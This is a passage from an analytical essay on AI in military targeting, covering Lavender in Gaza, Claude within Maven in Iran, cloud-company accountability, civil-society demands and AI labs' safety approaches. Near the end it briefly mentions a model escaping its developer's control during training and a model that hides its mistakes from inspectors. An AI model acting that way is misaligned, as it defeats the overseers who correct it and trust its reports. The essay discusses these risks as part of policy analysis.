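Abraham also blames policy, but he doesn't think the army could have carried it out without AI. He says that at the start of the war it didn't know who most of the junior militants were, and that it needed AI to mark tens of thousands of people. Israeli officers have said publicly that their tools produce as many targets in days as the army used to produce in a year. If that is right, a ban on Lavender would have slowed the bombing of homes considerably. It would not have changed the rules on civilian deaths, which commanders could have applied to shorter lists drawn up by hand.

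In August 2025 Abraham and The Guardian's Emma Graham-Harrison reported on a classified Israeli database. According to Common Dreams, it showed that by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants, which implies that at least 83% of the Palestinians it had killed were civilians. The calculation counts everyone killed who was not in the database as a civilian, so the percentage would be lower if some of them were fighters the army never identified. It also covers the whole war, including deaths unrelated to AI. Still, the figure makes the army's account of careful individual checks harder to accept.

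### The charge of genocide

Access Now's title accuses Israel of genocide, and in May 2026 it signed a letter to Microsoft stating that UN bodies and courts had "confirmed" war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The international court decisions the letter cites do not find that Israel committed genocide. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice found that some of the acts alleged appeared "capable of falling within the provisions" of the Genocide Convention, and it ordered Israel to protect civilians. The order was provisional, and the court has yet to decide whether those acts were genocide. The International Criminal Court's arrest warrants of November 2024, for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, are for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

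A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the report and denies the charge, saying it is fighting Hamas in self-defence. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and an error rate cannot prove intent. The complaint that officers bombed people without properly checking who they were does not depend on whether the courts find that Israel committed genocide.

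### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google and Amazon have supplied the Israeli government with cloud computing since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion framework, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal group. On 16 May 2024 Access Now wrote to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. The letter, summarised in Access Now's *Hey Google*, asked how Israeli authorities were using Google's technology and what the company had done to investigate and reduce the harm. Access Now argued that Google risked being directly linked to abuses by serving a customer that used similar tools to commit them. It did not claim that Lavender ran on Google's servers.

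Google publicly says Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) contrasts this with press reports that the contract may let Israel use anything in Google's cloud catalogue for any purpose. EFF has sent its own letters to Google and Amazon since late 2024. By April 2026, Amazon had ignored them, and Google had repeatedly promised to answer but had not done so. EFF concedes that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for every company, but says companies should act on credible risk without waiting for such evidence.

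In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or AI to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, so its review could not have found everything. That August The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

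Abraham has since described this as independent confirmation of the reporting, but Microsoft said only that it had evidence for "elements" of it, namely the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Its investigators read the company's own records, not the customer's files, so they could not say whether the stored calls had helped anyone choose a bombing target, as sources in Unit 8200 allege.

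In Access Now's *Microsoft* statement, Marwa Fatafta, the group's policy director for the Middle East and North Africa, called the company's cut-off "commendable" but incomplete. In a letter published in October 2025, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, from May 2026, cites leaked documents showing that the Israeli military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools had reached 64 times its September 2023 level by March 2024. The signatories asked Microsoft to publish its investigation in full.

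Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published on 4 June 2026, leaves the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promises stricter human rights checks before national security contracts and a new channel for employees to raise concerns. The summary doesn't list the services Microsoft disabled. The company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud and AI services, including translation. The Institute for Human Rights and Business reports in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that Microsoft also removed many senior executives of its Israeli operations.

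Microsoft disabled some services, which is the kind of leverage companies are expected to use under the UN Guiding Principles, and it needed only its own business records to do so. It is less clear how much this protected Palestinians, because Microsoft mentions in its summary press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

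## The call to halt military AI and its difference from AI companies' safety work

Pressure on one cloud company achieves little if an army can move its data to another supplier. In June 2026, Access Now addressed governments and the whole AI industry in its *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, written with Amnesty International. The signatories ask companies and states to keep AI out of the military kill chain, the sequence from finding and tracking a target to attacking it and assessing the result.

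According to Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026), the group stopped accepting signatures on 22 June. The final list has 137 organisations and 165 individuals. More than 50 of the individuals work at Google or Google DeepMind and seven at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though they signed for themselves, not their employers. Nobody on the list gives Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, as an employer. Access Now's co-founder Brett Solomon signed as an individual. Mayoral Baños and Geybulla did not, so their support again comes through the organisation they lead.

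### Claude and Maven in Iran

The signatories' newest example is the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which analyses large amounts of intelligence data and came out of a Pentagon project started in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

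Claude ran inside Maven, which helped the military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US commanders used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean anything from spotting a radar in a satellite picture to recommending a strike on it, and the signatories concede that much remains unclear about what AI did.

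On the first day a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found their own side responsible. That finding doesn't show whether software proposed the school as a target.

### What the signatories demand

Four of the demands have no end date:

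- Companies should not enter or fulfil contracts with militaries or armed groups that "commit possible violations of international law".
- Companies should not sell, transfer, service or export AI decision-support systems for kill chains and human targeting. This includes target-generation systems and remote biometric surveillance.
- States should stop using AI tools in military targeting.
- States should disclose how they now use AI in hostilities.

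The only temporary demand is that companies not sell AI for non-lethal purposes in military decision-making, such as a language model that summarises supply reports for a commander, "until genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight, and transparency is made possible". Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough information, time and authority to change or refuse a decision to use force.

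Read literally, the demand about contracts would stop a company from selling anything, even payroll software, to the army of a democracy under invasion. Any army that fights is likely to face credible allegations of violations, and the demand covers possible violations. The signatories make no exception for self-defence. That matters in Ukraine, where both sides use AI to recognise targets and guide weapons, and a side that halted alone could lose the war.

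### Why human approval may not be enough

The signatories reject the idea that a human in the loop or guardrails inside a model can "at present" prevent the harm. They blame the speed and volume of AI-assisted targeting, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose ten officers work a 12-hour shift and a proper check of one target takes two hours. They can check 60 targets. If software proposes 1,000, they have about seven minutes for each, unless the army finds more than 150 extra officers or does not pursue most of the targets.

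Those seven minutes are also less useful than they seem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. An officer who has seen the software get nine targets right will probably approve the tenth. If the tenth is wrong, the officer may not be able to tell from the screen, because officers often can't see which data produced the recommendation or how reliable the data were.

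Human Rights Watch adds a legal point that the joint statement lacks. The precautions that are feasible depend partly on how much time attackers have, but an army that chose a faster method of attack should not be able to use the time pressure this creates to excuse checking less.

Guardrails inside a model have a different weakness, because the model can't detect how carefully people will review its output. Developers can train it to refuse to steer an armed drone autonomously, but a request to rank 50 buildings by military importance looks the same whether an officer will spend a day on each building or approve the whole list in five minutes. A developer without access to the classified network may not know which will happen either.

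The phrase "at present" in the 2026 wording leaves open that better systems might one day be acceptable, whereas the 2021 biometric letter ruled out safeguards permanently. Giulio Coppi, Access Now's senior humanitarian officer, makes a similar concession in Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. He argues that companies' military AI should be designed to reduce risks to civilians "or not be developed at all".

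This fits badly with the demand that states halt AI targeting with no end date. The drafting may be loose, or the signatories may think that cheap, fast targeting would make war more destructive even if the software made no mistakes, since they write that their concerns go beyond malfunctions. If so, they should say that better technology would not satisfy them.

Human Rights Watch did not sign. Its own position is easier to apply because it sets conditions that an army could at least try to meet. It and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would end once states had ensured, among other things, that the data were lawful and reliable, that users could mentally handle the pace of work, and that investigators could trace how a system reached its output.

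### Precision, and the claim that military AI is unavoidable

The White House said in April that the US had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and that all were legitimate. That is over 340 a day. If only 1% were mistakes, there would be more than 130 wrongful strikes, and an error rate that low would be hard to detect from outside.

Defenders of military AI say that it makes attacks more precise. The signatories reply that real deployments have made war more destructive. Both sides need a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, in similar fighting, and neither has one. Even a precise bomb will destroy the wrong house if the intelligence is wrong. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that the scale and pace of the Iran strikes were what was new, which supports the signatories on speed but doesn't settle the question of accuracy.

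OpenAI (2026) defended its military work in a reply to Amnesty International on 12 May 2026, writing that military use of AI was "increasingly unavoidable" and that the question was how to limit the harm. It listed three red lines in its agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also promised technical guardrails and embedded staff to oversee the work.

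The contract is looser than this summary. OpenAI's published wording lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limit on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department can change its own policy. None of the red lines clearly stops an officer from asking the model for a list of targets and approving it. Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company doesn't get to decide how the Pentagon uses its technology.

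If one company refuses to supply armies with AI, another will do it instead, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven. This weakens the case for boycotts by single companies, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to supply armies.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic bars two military uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and it lost the customer when it tried to impose these limits. It considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the signatories of the joint statement quote that judgement with approval. The limits still allow Claude to help people choose targets and to help monitor people who are not American. Access Now would halt the use of AI in targeting and treats privacy as a right that doesn't depend on nationality. Amnesty International wrote to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic had not replied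 when the joint statement came out.

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. WRTV's *OpenAI CEO says company adding safeguards after criticism over Pentagon AI deal* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had said it would not use the technology for the purposes Anthropic feared. The dispute was therefore mainly over who had the power to decide how the technology was used.

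The courts have split. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling, in a separate case, remained in effect. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the petition was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The Pentagon had meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's tools, as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las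 herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports.

Access Now and its co-signatories cite the dispute as evidence that companies have little control once they sign a military contract. Anthropic kept to its terms, but the Pentagon moved the work to other companies' models. A boycott by every supplier would prevent this, though an army can also build its own system, as Israel's did with Lavender. Only a law that binds the army itself would deal with both problems.

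### Rules without a halt, and the UN decision

Such a law could stop short of a ban and instead cap the number of targets each reviewer handles in a day, require a record of the time spent on each, and oblige the army to check after strikes whom it had killed. These rules would directly address the seven-minute problem, but they would be hard to enforce. In Buenos Aires, it took a lawsuit to discover that officials had broken the rules on facial recognition, and armies classify the records a court would need.

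Governments have so far preferred voluntary declarations on "responsible" military AI, which Human Rights Watch considers too abstract. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act does not apply to defence.

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). An earlier draft provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

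The new rules would probably not cover Lavender or Maven. The talks concern weapons that can identify and engage targets with varying degrees of autonomy, whereas these systems leave the attack to people. Negotiators could still write a duty of human control that extends to the choice of targets, but states that oppose binding rules on killer robots are unlikely to accept broader ones. A separate UN process on military AI includes decision support, and had reached the stage of informal exchanges in June 2026.

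### "Science fiction risks"

Access Now has also disagreed with people who worry about AI for other reasons. Its undated *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* must be from late 2024, probably September or soon after, because it refers to the AI Act as adopted that year, a UN advisory report as just released and the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as still to come.

In the essay, Access Now complains about the growing influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some of its supporters think advanced AI could end human civilisation, and they fund groups that lobby on the subject. Access Now calls their approach "radically utilitarian" and misaligned with human rights, and links some groups "at the fringes" to racist and eugenicist ideas. It says they drain regulators' energy with "fear-mongering over science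 fiction risks that will never materialize" while governments ignore surveillance and other abuses that are already happening.

The worry about utilitarianism has some force, because someone who weighs present rights against trillions of possible future lives can justify nearly any sacrifice. But people can fear a catastrophe without making that calculation, because an AI that killed large numbers of people would violate their right to life. Whether a movement's predictions are true doesn't depend on the views of its fringe.

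Concern about extinction could distract lawmakers from surveillance, since attention is limited, but Access Now offers no evidence that it led them to drop a rule on surveillance. Its own examples instead point to governments that demanded exemptions for police, migration control and national security, and to companies that lobbied for weaker duties. Writers at Just Security likewise attribute the gaps in recent AI laws partly to national security concerns.

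The prediction is difficult to test because Access Now doesn't specify the risks. If Access Now means human extinction, nothing has refuted the prediction, and only a disaster could. But years without a disaster would not confirm it, because "never" also covers systems that nobody has built yet. Access Now gives no reason in the essay to think those systems will stay under control.

Machines that choose and attack people by themselves were once science fiction too. Governments have now agreed to develop rules for them, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots signed Access Now's joint statement. This history is a reason to distrust forecasts that dismiss a danger because it sounds far-fetched, though it is not evidence that AI could end civilisation.

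### How the approaches differ

Anthropic and OpenAI practise lab-centred safety, in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour and apply safeguards before and after release. OpenAI told Amnesty International that its usage policies limit what customers may do, and that its commercial models have safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with violence, persecution or mass domestic surveillance.

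Such safeguards may do little to protect a person on a target list. Armies want models that follow instructions, and a model that always did so could still rank houses to bomb. Access Now worries mainly about what powerful institutions do with AI that works as they intended. A boycott of military sales also has limits, since it would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control during training.

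Access Now and AI developers rely on different evidence. Access Now uses testimony, leaked documents and press investigations, usually after people have been harmed, and it rarely sees the software. Developers can test a dangerous scenario many times before release, but they may learn little about what a customer later does on a classified network. Developers' tests can reveal dangers earlier, while Access Now's sources are better at showing what happens to people once an army or police force has the system.

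Access Now and AI companies also disagree about who should decide. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes how the company drew up its own principles for national security and police work, with help from an outside expert and its staff. Access Now distrusts promises that a company can withdraw. Responding to the Paris summit of February 2025, it noted that Google had just dropped limits on using its AI for weapons and surveillance. It also objected that the organisers had given tech companies the platform and invited few civil society groups, especially from the global majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live). At the UN in July 2026, Access Now said that people need "agency" as well as access to AI.

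OpenAI and Access Now therefore propose different remedies. If OpenAI finds the Pentagon breaking its terms, it says it will work with the department to fix the problem. Access Now called at the UN for a halt to the development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of international law. This is narrower than the joint statement's call to halt all AI targeting, since it could allow a tool that helped soldiers avoid civilians, but it covers development as well as use.

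### Where they now agree

Access Now and OpenAI both want binding rules for some uses of AI. OpenAI supports legislation on some of the riskiest military uses, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and says companies should not settle these questions alone. At the UN, Access Now asked more broadly for binding standards on AI and surveillance technology.

OpenAI also told Amnesty International that military AI needs "ongoing scrutiny", but OpenAI and Access Now agree less about who should provide it. In its national security principles, OpenAI offers to help agencies, policymakers and oversight institutions understand what AI can do and where it fails. Access Now wants human rights defenders and the communities that AI affects to take part from the start. A regulator could require both, and each would catch things the other missed. For example, a technical inspector may notice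 that a model hides its mistakes, and a Palestinian rights group may know that families share phones.

Governments are the harder problem. OpenAI would leave many of the most consequential questions to the democratic process, but in Gaza and Iran governments themselves used AI to choose targets. A parliament could restrict AI companies and still exempt its own army, as the EU exempted defence from the AI Act.
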